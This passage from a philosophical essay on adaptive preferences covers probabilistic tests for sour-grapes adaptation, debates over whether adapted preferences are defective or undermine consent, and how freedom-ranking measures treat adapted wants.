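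Out of 1,000 islanders, then, 200 have adapted, and all of them name an available occupation as their favourite. So do 80 of the other 800. Of the 280 people whose favourite is available, 200, or 71%, have adapted. When the researcher learns that a particular woman's favourite is available, the probability that she has adapted rises from 20% to 71%.

If the island offered fifteen of the thirty occupations, half of the unadapted islanders would match by luck, and the probability would rise only to 33%. A match is therefore more suspicious when the feasible set is small. Elster said that small sets lead to adaptation more easily, and they also make a coincidental match less likely.

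However, some people's wants shaped their options. A woman who always wanted to fish might have moved to the island to do it. Suppose the researcher thinks 20% of the islanders have adapted, 40% moved there for the work they wanted, and 40% have wants unconnected with what the island offers.

| Explanation | Islanders out of 1,000 | Those who name an available occupation | Share of everyone who does |
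|---|---|---|---|
| Her wants adapted to the island | 200 | 200 | 31% |
| She moved there for the work | 400 | 400 | 63% |
| Her wants are unconnected with the island | 400 | 40 | 6% |

The probability of adaptation now rises only from 20% to 31%. The match is still good evidence against coincidence, but it isn't evidence for adaptation over moving for the work, because the researcher would expect a match either way. She should still think, as she did beforehand, that people who moved are twice as common as people who adapted.

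Options come to suit people in many ways besides migration. Shops stock what sells, parents pick a school with their child's tastes in mind, and some people limit their own options in advance, as Ulysses did. The available options may also be popular. If 60% of unadapted people everywhere would choose one of the island's three occupations, then 480 of the 800 in the first version would match by luck, and the 71% would fall to 29%.

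The assumption that adapted people always name something available is also too strong. In the experiments, people's opinions of what they couldn't have usually shifted without any sign that their favourite had changed. If only half of the adapted islanders name an available occupation, the first calculation gives 56% instead of 71%. In that case, 12% of the islanders who name something they can't have will have adapted, so a frustrated want is good evidence against adaptation but not proof.

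In all these calculations, the researcher knew that the island offered only three occupations. A government that knows only that someone is content has to infer what her options were. Suppose half of a population can choose any of the thirty occupations and always get their favourite, and the other half are like the islanders in the first version, 28% of whom get their favourite. If a person has her favourite, the probability that she had all thirty to choose from is 78%. Her contentment is therefore evidence that her options are wide, though it would be weaker evidence if adaptation were more common. If everybody with three options adapted, the probability would be 50%, and the government could learn nothing about her options from her contentment.

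On these assumptions, adaptation can make contentment worthless as evidence of freedom, but it can't make contentment evidence of constraint. Contentment would be evidence of constraint only if people with more options were less content than people with fewer, as happened among the soldiers in *The American Soldier*.

### Elster's rule against reversals

Someone whose favourite option is available may have trained herself to want it. Elster wanted to distinguish this kind of character planning from adaptation without direct evidence of how the want arose. He tentatively proposed the condition that a change in a person's options should not reverse any of her strict preferences. In symbols, if P₁ and P₂ are her strict preferences with feasible sets S₁ and S₂, there should be no x and y for which x P₁ y and y P₂ x. The condition covers everything she can rank, including things she can't have.

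Elster allowed a change in options to turn a strict preference into a tie, or a tie into a strict preference. A person who can no longer get either of two things doesn't need to rank them, but she may need to if both become available. A character planner may also come to value an available option as highly as one she has lost. If she comes to value it more highly, Elster thought she has gone further than necessary, which fits his view that adaptation tends to overshoot. He thought it plainly irrational to reverse the ranking of two old options in response to a new set. When the fox gives up on grapes, he has no reason to change his mind about whether raspberries are better than strawberries.

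Elster's main example, which he offered as a conjecture, is a man sent to a concentration camp. While free, the man would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp he can only be a prisoner or a guard, and his ranking changes.

| Situation | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Civilian | Prisoner | Guard |
| In the camp, adapted | Guard | Civilian | Prisoner |
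| In the camp, Stoic | Civilian and prisoner tied | | Guard |

In every row the man can have his favourite option, or one of two tied favourites, so we can't identify the adapted man from that alone. But the adapted man has reversed two of his preferences. He used to rank civilian and prisoner above guard, and now ranks both below it. The Stoic has reversed no preferences and has only stopped minding whether he is a civilian or a prisoner, which Elster thought would show true self-mastery.

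The reversal between guard and free civilian is better evidence of adaptation than the one between guard and prisoner. A free man may not know how hungry prisoners are, so a month in the camp might teach him that he would rather be a guard than a prisoner. Hunger can't explain why he would rather be a guard than a free civilian, since civilians eat too. Mongin has the same doubt about this example as about the Industrial Revolution example, because a free man may have had no real opinion about camp life until he was in a camp.

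### Reversals without adaptation, and adaptation without reversals

People also reverse their preferences for reasons unrelated to sour grapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing. She takes nothing because she doesn't want to be greedy, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. The same entry describes a man who would stay for tea at a friend's house rather than go home, but who hurries home when the friend offers him tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his friend. Both reverse a preference because their options changed, but neither has adapted in Elster's sense.

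One could plausibly reply that Erna's options differ in the two cases, because taking the last piece of fruit is different from taking one of two. But if we may redescribe options whenever we like, no choice ever counts as reversing a preference. The man in the camp could say that being a civilian in a country with camps is not what he used to rank first. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. If he is right, applying Elster's condition requires some understanding of why the person chose as she did, which is the evidence the condition was supposed to replace.

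Some of Elster's own examples also have possible explanations other than adaptation. A farm labourer who moves to the city comes to prefer mechanised farming, which he used to rank last. He may have adapted to city life, but he may also have learned in a factory how much backache machines prevent. Elster also observed that the relative prestige of old occupations changes when a country modernises. But a blacksmith in a town full of factories does different work for different customers, so the new ranking may reflect a change in the job rather than in people's preferences.

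A release from adaptation can also involve a reversal. If the firm changed its rules and the office worker's ambition returned, she would rank the manager's post above her own job again, so Elster's condition counts against the recovery as much as against the original adaptation. Mongin raised this kind of objection about the workers of the Industrial Revolution. Elster might answer that he offered two alternative signs of release. He took a favourite that is out of reach as proof of release, and used the absence of reversals only where the favourite is still available. Even so, a reversal doesn't show which of the two rankings is the adapted one.

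Adaptation also often happens without a reversal. A fox who lowers his opinion of grapes until he likes them only as much as blackberries has gone from preferring grapes to being indifferent. He meets Elster's condition as fully as the Stoic does, although his is a plain case of sour grapes. The students in the experiment on tuition fees also meet it. If adaptation is usually as modest as theirs, the condition will miss most of it.

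### Changing the options

The researcher could learn much more by changing which occupations are open to the islanders. If she moved them to a second island that offered only mining, baking and teaching, those who had come to the first island to fish should still want to fish. Those who had adapted to the first island should come to want one of the three new occupations.

But Elster recognised that people with adapted wants may instead stop adapting and start wanting something that neither island offers. Nor does anyone know how long to wait for wants to change. If the firm offers the office worker the manager's post and she turns it down, she may never have wanted to manage, or she may have grown so used to not wanting the post that the offer came too late. Moving people also gives them new information, so a fisherman who comes to prefer baking may have learned that bakers stay dry, rather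 than adapted his wants to his new options.

Learning and adaptation are easier to separate in theory than in practice. *A model of non-informational preference change* proposes that people can change their minds about an option without new information, because different features of it come to matter to them. This opposes the standard assumption that people's fundamental preferences are fixed and that only new information changes their minds about particular options. The office worker may have learned nothing new about the manager's post but now care about free evenings instead of authority.

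This suggests a test in which people whose options haven't changed get the same information. If the office worker lost interest because she heard how late managers work, then colleagues who still have a chance of promotion should lose some interest when they hear it too. Laurin and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with their American and Indian phone bans. But the test works only for facts that one person can tell another, and not for what someone learns from three months of managing people.

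Elster's test for learning from experience was to restore the old options and see whether the old preferences return. Reversing a colostomy comes close to this test. A colostomy diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 195 people who had had colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed, and 567 members of the public. The survey used a time trade-off, which asks people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live the rest in good health. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as people who had never had one.

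By Elster's test, the current patients' more favourable view of life with a colostomy looks like adaptation, because it seems to have disappeared when normal bowel function returned. But Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients may have misremembered their lives and relied on a theory about how a colostomy must have affected them. If so, they may have learned that life with a colostomy was better than they had feared, and then forgotten it. Restoring the old options therefore separates adaptation from learning only if people remember what they learned. The study also compared different people instead of following the same people through the operation, and patients who expected a reversal may never have adapted much.

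### Asking for more than a favourite

The researcher can test for adaptation without moving anybody if she can get the islanders to rank all thirty occupations. If an islander's ranking is unconnected with the island, the chance that the island's three occupations will take her top three places is 1 in 4,060. A woman who moved there to fish would put fishing first, but she has no reason to rank boatbuilding and sheep farming above the other twenty-seven, and the chance of her doing so is 1 in 406. Her favourite alone can't show whether she adapted to the island or moved there for the work, but if she puts all three at the top, adaptation becomes much more likely.

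These odds exaggerate what a real ranking would show. The island's occupations are all outdoor work, so a woman who loves the outdoors might rank all three highly wherever she lived. An islander might also have come to prefer her own job without changing her opinion of the other two. Asking people to rank the jobs is safer than asking them to score them. *It must be awful for them* found that people's own health affected how they distinguished between milder and more severe conditions when rating them, so a change in scores need not mean a change in wants.

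The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people seem to have preferences between things they can't choose, such as one version of Paradise over another. This counts against the objection, which some economists would make, that a preference nobody can act on is not a real preference. Mongin accepts that shoppers can judge goods they can't afford, but shoppers know roughly what those goods are like. An islander who has never met an accountant can rank accountancy twenty-eighth on a list, but that ranking tells us very little about what she would want if she knew the work.

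The office worker's reasons may reveal more than her ranking of the options. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argued that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox still likes sweet, juicy fruit and has turned only against these grapes. If the office worker says that she has no interest in managing, but envies managers at other firms and urges her daughter to become one, her ranking has changed but her reasons have not. A planner would have reconsidered what she valued about the post. But someone who adapted long ago may have since brought her other opinions into line. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, also reports the objection that Bovens's account overlooks some important kinds of adaptation.

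Colburn's own account suggests telling people the suspected explanation for their wants. He thinks the true explanation of an adapted want has to stay hidden from the person who has it, because it would no longer be the right explanation if she knew it. He compares this with a cinema that makes its audience want ice cream by flashing advertisements too briefly to notice. A customer who finds out may reject the desire or find other reasons for it. If the office worker still doesn't want the post after hearing that she may have adapted, either she never adapted or she has since found better reasons. If she changes her mind, the researcher may have exposed an adaptation or talked her into wanting the post.

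A person's statement that she chose her wants doesn't settle whether her options shaped them. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who wants to be an obedient wife and therefore wants to stop being reluctant to wash the dishes. Like Elster's character planner, she has a desire about her own desires. But Colburn says she may have acquired her ideal of obedience by adapting to a society that offers independent women very little.

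### Looking back

An old diary or survey can show that the office worker once wanted the manager's post, but not why she stopped wanting it. People also change their minds as they grow older, and her earlier ambition may have come from her parents or classmates.

Memory is less reliable than a record made at the time, as Laurin's study of smokers suggested. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* compared how people with spinal cord injuries rated their health at the time with what they predicted and later recalled. They expected an improvement of 0.16 on a rating scale between the first interview and the third, but their ratings rose by only 0.06. At the third interview, they recalled an improvement of 0.06 since the second, although their ratings had fallen by 0.02. The recall differences were small and could have been due to chance, and the patients were reporting their health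 rather than what they wanted. Still, researchers who ask people what they used to want, or what they would want in other circumstances, should expect similar errors.

### People who never had the option

Most of these tests fail for someone like Jayamma, who has no earlier wants or wider options to go back to. She could rank ways of life she has never seen, but she would be guessing. Her reasons may also be coherent, because she has held them all her life. Researchers could offer her new options, but if she came to want them, that would not show whether she had been released from adaptation, learned something, or formed a want for the first time.

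For such people, the best evidence comes from comparing them with people who differ only in their options, as Beaman and colleagues did with villages in West Bengal. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 girls want to stay at school in villages that have had women leaders, compared with 40 of every 100 in similar villages that haven't. At least 20 of the 60 uninterested girls in the second group would then have wanted to stay if a woman had led their village. The true number could be higher, since a woman leader might put some other girls off. But the comparison can't identify those girls, so a teacher can't use it to tell whether a particular girl would have wanted to stay. Researchers also can't make the comparison where no woman has ever led a village, because they have no second group of girls to ask.

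## Are adapted preferences always defective?

Suppose the office worker's employer concludes, after running every test he can, that the firm's refusals ended her ambition. Philosophers disagree about whether he could then discount her liking for her present job as a kind of mistake. Elster would have had some sympathy with doing so, since he treated sour grapes as one way people's wants become irrational. Several philosophers think an adapted preference can be as sound as any other, and those who consider it defective disagree about why.

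### Wanting something for the wrong reason

Some apparent adaptation is only settling for second best. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch (2020) imagines a teenager who would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent for music and studies philosophy instead. Her preference for philosophy over law hasn't changed. She has adapted only if she comes to prefer philosophy to music and would turn down a composer's career even if she could have one. Similarly, a fox that walks off hungry, still thinking the grapes are sweet, has not adapted, and neither has a fox that could reach them but decides the climb is too dangerous.

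If the teenager does adapt, Enoch thinks there is usually something irrational about it. A good reason to want something is normally a fact about that thing. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to believe it if you can, but the money is no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the teenager will be happier if she stops longing for music, but this doesn't make philosophy the better career. Her reason is the wrong kind because it concerns the effects of having the preference.

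Enoch concludes that adapting may still be the best thing a person can do. For someone who cannot escape an oppressive marriage, it may be how she survives. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether the benefits of having an attitude are always the wrong kind of reason for having it. He also doesn't think this fault by itself weakens a person's consent. If the teenager lost interest in music because she couldn't be a composer, and she now lets you take her instruments, you have not stolen them.

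Donald Bruckner's earlier defence of adaptive preferences suggests an answer to Enoch. Bruckner held that people normally have some reason to pursue whatever they want, and that this includes adapted wants if the person endorses them on reflection. The teenager may have turned against music to escape disappointment. But on reflection at twenty-five, she may find that she loves arguing about philosophy and wouldn't swap it for anything. She then has reasons of the right kind, whatever started the change.

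It is hard to say how much reflection is enough. A careless person might endorse circular preferences, such as tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. But if people had to know everything about their alternatives first, hardly anyone's preferences would pass. Bruckner acknowledged both problems and left them open.

Enoch describes a harder case, in which a woman goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do this, wants to be the kind of woman who wants it, and has no conflicting desire. Enoch thinks her wholehearted endorsement may be a sign of how deeply oppression has shaped her. Her endorsement can't show that she ever had a fair chance to value anything else, though it may show that she reasons well from what she values.

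In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Tore Sandven objected to Elster's whole approach. He denied that adjusting one's desires to what is possible fundamentally conflicts with being rational and autonomous. He thought that Elster, like rational choice theory generally, relied on a defective idea of human experience and rationality. Sandven has a point, because sensible people don't form all their desires before looking at what the world allows. Elster could reply that he had no objection to people adjusting their desires knowingly, as character planners do, but he would then need to explain why it matters whether they notice the adjustment.

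### Wants that depend on going unnoticed

Colburn thinks Elster never explained why adaptation is bad. Elster treated autonomous wants as those left after we remove the ones formed irrationally, including by adaptation. So he can't say adaptation is bad because it damages autonomy, since his account of autonomy already assumes that adaptation is bad. The trouble can't simply be that adaptation is unconscious, either. People rarely decide to be hungry or sleepy, and we don't think this makes them less autonomous.

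Colburn's own answer builds on the claim he illustrated with the cinema advertisements, that the true explanation of an adapted want has to stay hidden from the person who has it. A hungry man can know why he wants lunch and go on wanting it for that reason, but a fox who realizes he dislikes the grapes because he can't reach them can't go on disliking them for that reason. Colburn concludes that the fox hasn't decided for himself what to want, which autonomy requires. A character planner has, because she knows why she is changing. Colburn even allows that she could let an expert change her wants by hidden methods and still be autonomous, since she would have made the important decision openly.

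Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, later went further, proposing that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no hidden explanation. On this view, if the office worker prefers her present job only because she has adapted, she gains nothing from satisfying that preference. That is hard to accept if she looks forward to going to work.

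Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had not shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed this way. He accused Colburn of confusing what causes a preference with what justifies it. A hidden advertisement may make a man start wanting ice cream, but it isn't the reason he would give for buying one. If he finds out about the advertisement and still wants ice cream because he likes the taste, his preference seems sound. Bruckner added that a preference may last for a different reason than the one that caused it to begin.

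Colburn could answer that a hidden influence is harmful only if the person would disown the preference on learning of it, and Bruckner saw signs that Colburn was sympathetic to this. But that would make Colburn's test close to Bruckner's. Bruckner said that if he revised his earlier defence, he would make it clearer that people must reflect on how they came to have a preference, as well as on what they prefer. Without the condition that the person would disown the preference, Colburn has to find fault with a man who never hears about the advertisement and wouldn't mind if he did, though it is difficult to say what that man has lost.

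### Can injustice spoil consent?

Enoch thinks the more serious defect is a lack of full autonomy, which arises when an injustice to the person shaped the preference. In his version of the fable, the fox had a right to the grapes and could easily reach them, but Aesop moved them out of reach because he needed a story. The fox's new distaste for grapes is then not fully his own. The same is true of the preference of the woman who starves herself, because the society that shaped it routinely violates her rights.

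Enoch thinks a woman could go hungry for her husband without any failure of autonomy if she did it out of pure love, in a place where nobody expected it of her. The problem, in his view, is therefore not what a person wants. He also thinks an injustice in a preference's history doesn't always undermine autonomy. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano, the man may develop a lasting love of playing. Enoch thinks that love is the man's own because the injustice was incidental to it, though he admits he can't state the rule exactly. He also allows that people can make an unjustly shaped preference their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and then endorsing it.

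The consequences for consent are serious. Other people normally have a reason not to interfere with a woman's choices, simply because the choices are hers. Enoch argues that this reason weakens, and may vanish, the more an injustice has shaped the preference behind the choice. He calls this conclusion dangerous and qualifies it heavily. Losing one reason against interfering doesn't give anyone a reason to interfere, and interference often fails or does damage. Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether a woman has adapted or has sensibly picked the best of a bad set of options, in which case her choice keeps its full protection. Doctors face a version of this problem when, as Pennings and Symons discuss in *First among equals?*, a patient's preference rests on social injustice and may help perpetuate it. They ask whether such a preference should carry the usual authority.

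Richard Pettigrew offers a counterexample to Enoch in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024). A gay man in a severely homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't stop the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time, the work becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now rather overcome the oppression with his allies, even if he could do it alone. His preference adapted because of oppression, but Pettigrew hesitates to call his activism less than autonomous. Enoch might answer that the man has made the preference his own, but Enoch's account would then depend heavily on an exception whose details he has mostly left open.

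Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and raises both to want the roles they will get. Nobody's preferences are extreme, and everybody's are satisfied. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are defective, but according to Enoch, whether they are defective depends on whether the society is unjust.

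Enoch could escape the circle by finding the injustice outside people's preferences. If the society would refuse a man's role to any woman who asked for one, that looks unjust no matter how contented the women are. But Enoch would then have to judge the society by the options it allows people before considering what they want.

Pettigrew proposes an alternative in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He thinks unjust pressure can produce preferences in several ways, only some of which undermine consent. Suppose your family punished you whenever you wanted something for yourself, so you learned to want only what other people want. You now sincerely offer a guest an ornament from your shelf. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the guest to take it, though less wrong than if he had threatened you. He has similar doubts about the consent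 of a patient who agrees to a risky operation because everything around her has taught her that a life without work is worthless.

Pettigrew contrasts these cases with that of Holt, who never wanted children but has one because society and a partner make it hard to refuse. While raising the child, Holt comes to see once-dull games as a way of forming a bond. He thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective. In the earlier cases, the punishing family left you little room to make up your own mind, and the patient lacked access to other ways of thinking. Holt's situation was also unjust, but it forced Holt only to pay attention to parenthood, not to like it.

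This would explain the activist too, since he came to value working with others by doing it. It is less clear what Pettigrew should conclude about Jayamma. She had paid attention to her way of life for years but, unlike Holt, had never lived any other.

### Is adaptation a red herring?

Dale Dorsey thinks that adaptation has distracted philosophers from whatever is wrong in these cases. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples are troubling, but he argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. If the woman who starves herself would have wanted to do so whatever her options, she would still be malnourished, and her family would still be treating her unfairly. The teenager who gave up music, on the other hand, adapted without obvious harm. Adaptation therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem.

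*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (*Utilitas*, 2020) argues, in reply to Dorsey, that some adaptations involve a distinctive error in reasoning. Suppose a woman choosing between two cars cares more about fuel economy than about an elegant interior, because she has a long drive to work. Then the economical car becomes unavailable. It makes sense for her to buy the other one. But if she decides that economy was never very important, she has made a mistake, because her drive is as long as before and the car's unavailability is no reason to care less about fuel economy. The article is mainly about people who change the content of their reasons, but it finds the same error in people who, like her, change only the weight they give their reasons.

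On this account, it is not a mistake to let an option's unavailability count in an overall decision, so many adapted preferences are not defective. The account also applies only to people who have changed their minds, so it may leave out someone who was raised to have her preference. Dorsey could add that the error is ordinary. A salesman who persuades himself that fuel economy doesn't matter, because all the cars he sells use a lot of fuel, makes much the same mistake without adapting to any limit on what he can have himself.

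### The same life judged at fifteen and at thirty

Whether an adapted preference is good for someone may also depend on when we ask. Terlazzo has argued this about transformative experiences, which change people so much that they want different things afterwards. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl can either marry or stay at school, and either choice will change what she wants. Here are some invented scores for how good her life would be for her at thirty.

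| What she did at fifteen | Her life at thirty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Married, and came to want married life | She stays married | 7 |
| Married, and came to want married life | She leaves to start a career | 4 |
| Stayed at school, and came to want a career | She has the career | 9 |

Terlazzo argues that a married woman can be better off staying as she is at thirty, because leaving would give her a life she no longer wants, even though she would have done better at fifteen to stay at school. According to Terlazzo, both judgements can be true on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

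If Terlazzo is right, it can be a mistake both to break up a contented marriage and to steer the next girl into one. But saying that a life at 9 is better than a life at 7 means comparing lives that suit women with different wants. The ordinal utilitarians in Elster's argument about the Industrial Revolution couldn't make that comparison, so Terlazzo's conclusion requires a theory of well-being that allows it.

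### Disability

Some disabled people say they wouldn't want a cure. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) opposed dismissing such preferences as adaptive. She has argued that the capability approach would dismiss the preferences of many physically disabled people in this way.

One reason she might worry is that Khader's definition counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's flourishing. To apply it to a blind man who is content to be blind, we must first decide that blindness is bad for him, so we can't then use the label to explain away his testimony that it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly rejects defining disability as harmful because that would settle in advance how disability affects well-being. Elster's definition doesn't mention harm, so we could apply it to the blind man without assuming that blindness is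 bad for him. But even if he had adapted in Elster's sense, it wouldn't follow that he was wrong about his life.

People can also become happy with a condition without coming to prefer it. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton's claim that people with permanent colostomies are happier than they expected to be, and happier than people with temporary ones, but would still rather not have one.

In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon (2020) thinks critics and defenders of the label "adaptive preference" have been talking about different things. Begon distinguishes "well-being" adaptive preferences, which are a poor guide to what is good for a person, from "justice" adaptive preferences, which are a poor guide to what society owes her, and holds that only the well-being kind are irrational. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair has built her life around the few buildings in her town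 that she can enter, and says she has no wish to visit the others. Her life may indeed be going well, but her answer doesn't excuse the council from building ramps.

The distinction may not satisfy everyone offended by the label, because Begon also holds that all adaptive preferences are non-autonomous. A woman who has thought hard about her life may resent being told that her preferences are non-autonomous as much as being called irrational.

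### Preferring whatever one is used to

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker believes that we can judge economic progress only if people's preferences are adaptive, but he uses the term differently from Elster. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he uses it to mean a kind of conservatism. People are reluctant to leave what they are used to, but once they do, they get used to the new situation and are reluctant to leave that too.

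Welfare economists judge an economy by how well it serves people's preferences. If the economy also changes those preferences, the standard depends on the thing being judged. Von Weizsäcker thinks such a standard may still be useful if we know how preferences change. Suppose a woman who is used to tea tries coffee and prefers it in spite of her habit. Once she is used to coffee, habit strengthens that preference, so she won't regard going back to tea as an improvement.

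Under certain technical assumptions, von Weizsäcker proves something similar for longer series of changes. If people's preferences are adaptive in his sense, and they accept only what they regard as improvements at the time, they will never return to where they started. He also proves that if no series of improvements can lead back to its starting point, we can score every situation so that each improvement raises the score. The man with the bread and wine had the opposite kind of preferences, and he welcomed a series of changes that left him poorer. If everyone were like him, economists could not recognise progress by asking people whether they welcomed each change.

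Unlike Enoch, von Weizsäcker would not ask where people's wants came from. A vote counts whatever led the voter to cast it, and he thinks a free society should treat people's other choices the same way. He also welcomes entrepreneurs who introduce things most people would have rejected beforehand but later approve of. Elster's worry about habituation applies here, because people who approve of whatever they are used to might have approved of a worse product just as readily. The theorems concern changes that people accept as improvements. The office worker didn't regard the firm's refusals as improvements when they happened, so the theorems don't make her later contentment evidence that they were.

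### Staying unmarried

Pettigrew gives the example of a lesbian in Britain in 2012 who prefers to stay unmarried because she can't marry the woman she loves. Same-sex couples couldn't marry anywhere in the UK until 2014. Suppose she reconsiders when the law changes. She knows how her preference began, but she has come to value a relationship that needs no certificate, and she decides not to marry. Bruckner would count her preference as rational, since she endorses it after considering both what she prefers and how she came to prefer it. Colburn could no longer point to a hidden explanation, and Enoch could say she had made the preference her own.

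If an interviewer had asked her in 2012 whether she wanted to marry, she would have said no then too, and he might have concluded that the law did her no harm. Enoch points out that someone who picks the best available option consents to it over the others, but not to having only those options. The same is true of someone who has good reasons for liking what she picked. To find out whether the law constrained her, the interviewer would have had to ask what would have happened if she had wanted to marry.

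## What do measures of freedom and power register when wants adapt?

If freedom is measured by how far people can do what they want, the marriage law took none from this woman, because she didn't want to marry. Isaiah Berlin rejected this measure because it implies that conditioning people out of their desires makes them freer. On his view, freedom depends mainly on how many things a person could do and how important they are, including things she doesn't want now but might come to want.

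In *Sour grapes*, Elster replied that Berlin's example was a special case. Conditioning is a form of manipulation, so the wants it produces aren't autonomous, and Elster agreed that satisfying them doesn't make anyone free. He said the same of wants that people have adapted without noticing, but made an exception for character planners. He proposed that a person is free if she is free to do everything she autonomously wants to do.

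This requires a test for autonomous wants, and Elster admitted that he didn't have one. He could list many ways in which wants go wrong, but he couldn't say that a want was autonomous just because it avoided them all. So he settled for a working definition in which, other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things she wants to do and is free both to do and not to do. The freedom not to do them is meant to exclude adapted wants.

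*Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) uses an example to show how far this definition works. Bob could be a doctor or a farmer, and would rather be a doctor. A new government then bans every university that teaches medicine, and Bob comes to prefer farming. His favourite career meets all of Elster's conditions before the ban, but not after it while he still wants to be a doctor. Once he prefers farming, the result depends on his other options. If farming is the only work left, he isn't free not to farm, so his adapted want adds nothing to his freedom. If he could also be a fisherman, the conditions are met again, because he wants to farm, is free to farm and is free not to. He then seems to have regained his freedom, even though he still can't become a doctor. The definition avoids this result only if somebody other than Bob decides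 that medicine was the more important career.

### Counting Bob's careers

Since about 1990, economists and philosophers have tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, use the idea of an essential option, meaning one whose removal would leave a person less free. To compare two sets, we first combine them, then decide which options in the combined set are essential, and finally count how many of those each set contains. In symbols, set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if and only if

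#[E(A ∪ B) ∩ A] ≥ #[E(A ∪ B) ∩ B],

where E picks out the essential options and # counts them.

The formula does not specify which options are essential, and whether Bob has lost freedom depends on how that is settled. Costella first supposes that an option is essential if it is Bob's current favourite in the combined set. Before the ban he has medicine and farming, and afterwards he has only farming. While he still prefers medicine, the earlier set contains one essential option and the later set contains none, so he has lost freedom. Once he prefers farming, each set contains one essential option, so the two sets rank equally and Bob appears to have regained his freedom by changing his mind.

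Economists normally rank sets of options by the best option in each. On this approach, extra options have value only if they lead a person to choose something better. Puppe and Xu show that their rule reduces to this ranking when each set has exactly one essential option.

If every option is essential, their rule becomes a simple count of options. Pattanaik and Xu derived this count from three axioms in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). By this count, Bob's freedom falls from two careers to one and stays there whatever he comes to want. Many people seem to judge freedom this way. In *Freedom counts*, a study covering several countries, Ferreira reports that a large majority of participants ranked sets of options by size when judging freedom. They used a much wider variety of rules when judging welfare, so the office worker's employer would be unusual if he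 equated her satisfaction with her freedom.

Counting options is flawed because it gives each one the same weight. Costella says Bob has no reason to choose being beaten to death. If the government banned medicine but added this option, Bob would still have two options, and the count would not change. One of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms also implies that everyone with a single option is equally free, so a man who can only farm would be as free as a man who can only be beaten to death. Berlin refers to the number and importance of a person's options, which avoids this problem but requires someone to judge importance.

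### Whose preferences are reasonable?

One compromise is to count the options that a reasonable person might want, whatever Bob wants. Puppe and Xu describe a version in which an option is essential if it comes first in at least one of a collection of preference rankings. Some reasonable people would rather be doctors and others farmers, so both careers are essential. Bob had two essential options and now has one, and his change of mind doesn't affect that count. The option of being beaten to death doesn't add to the count, because no reasonable person would rank it first.

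It is hard to decide which preferences belong in the collection. It might include the preferences of everyone in Bob's society, those of people in his social group, or those he could have in future. But suppose that thirty years after the ban, everyone in the country has grown up without medical schools and nobody wants to be a doctor. If we draw the collection from this population, medicine is no longer essential, and the measure misses the loss completely, just as it did when we used only Bob's preferences. A philosopher could keep the preference for medicine in the collection by arguing that it is reasonable to want to be a doctor whatever people in the country think. That brings back the dispute over who has the authority to draw up a list of capabilities.

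Costella discusses the philosopher Constanze Binder's proposal to use a person's own values to decide which preferences are reasonable. Bob's options are ranked on each of his values, and a preference is reasonable if it fits the points on which those rankings agree. If Bob cares about healing people and about working outdoors, medicine ranks higher on the first value and farming on the second. Since the rankings don't agree, he could reasonably prefer either career, and both are essential. Costella objects that this is demanding for Bob, who would have to know how every option ranks on each of his values, and for any researcher who has to get this information from him.

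Puppe and Xu point out another problem with their rule, which arises even when we know which options are essential. Suppose that three junior hospital jobs each add to a woman's freedom, unless she could be a surgeon, in which case they add nothing. The three junior jobs then offer more freedom than two kinds of farming, by three to two. Two kinds of farming offer more than surgery alone, by two to one. But surgery alone offers more than the three junior jobs, by one to nothing, so the rule can't put the three sets of options in order. This doesn't affect the comparison between Bob's earlier and later options, because all his later options were among his earlier ones. But a government can't always use the rule to rank its citizens from most to least free.

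### Choosing as self-expression

Costella thinks that we can keep using Bob's own preferences if we ask something different about them. She takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that one reason to value having a choice is that we express ourselves by choosing. When Bob chooses medicine, it says something about what he cares about, because he could have farmed. An unchosen option adds to what she calls the self-expressive value of a set if it meets three conditions:

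- The person can compare it with the best option in the set. Nobody can sensibly compare being a farmer with being the number nine.
- She isn't indifferent between the two. Someone who would happily toss a coin between an espresso and an Americano expresses nothing by picking one.
- It isn't worse in every way she cares about. Nothing Bob cares about speaks for being beaten to death, so he says no more about himself by refusing it than he does by choosing a good life.

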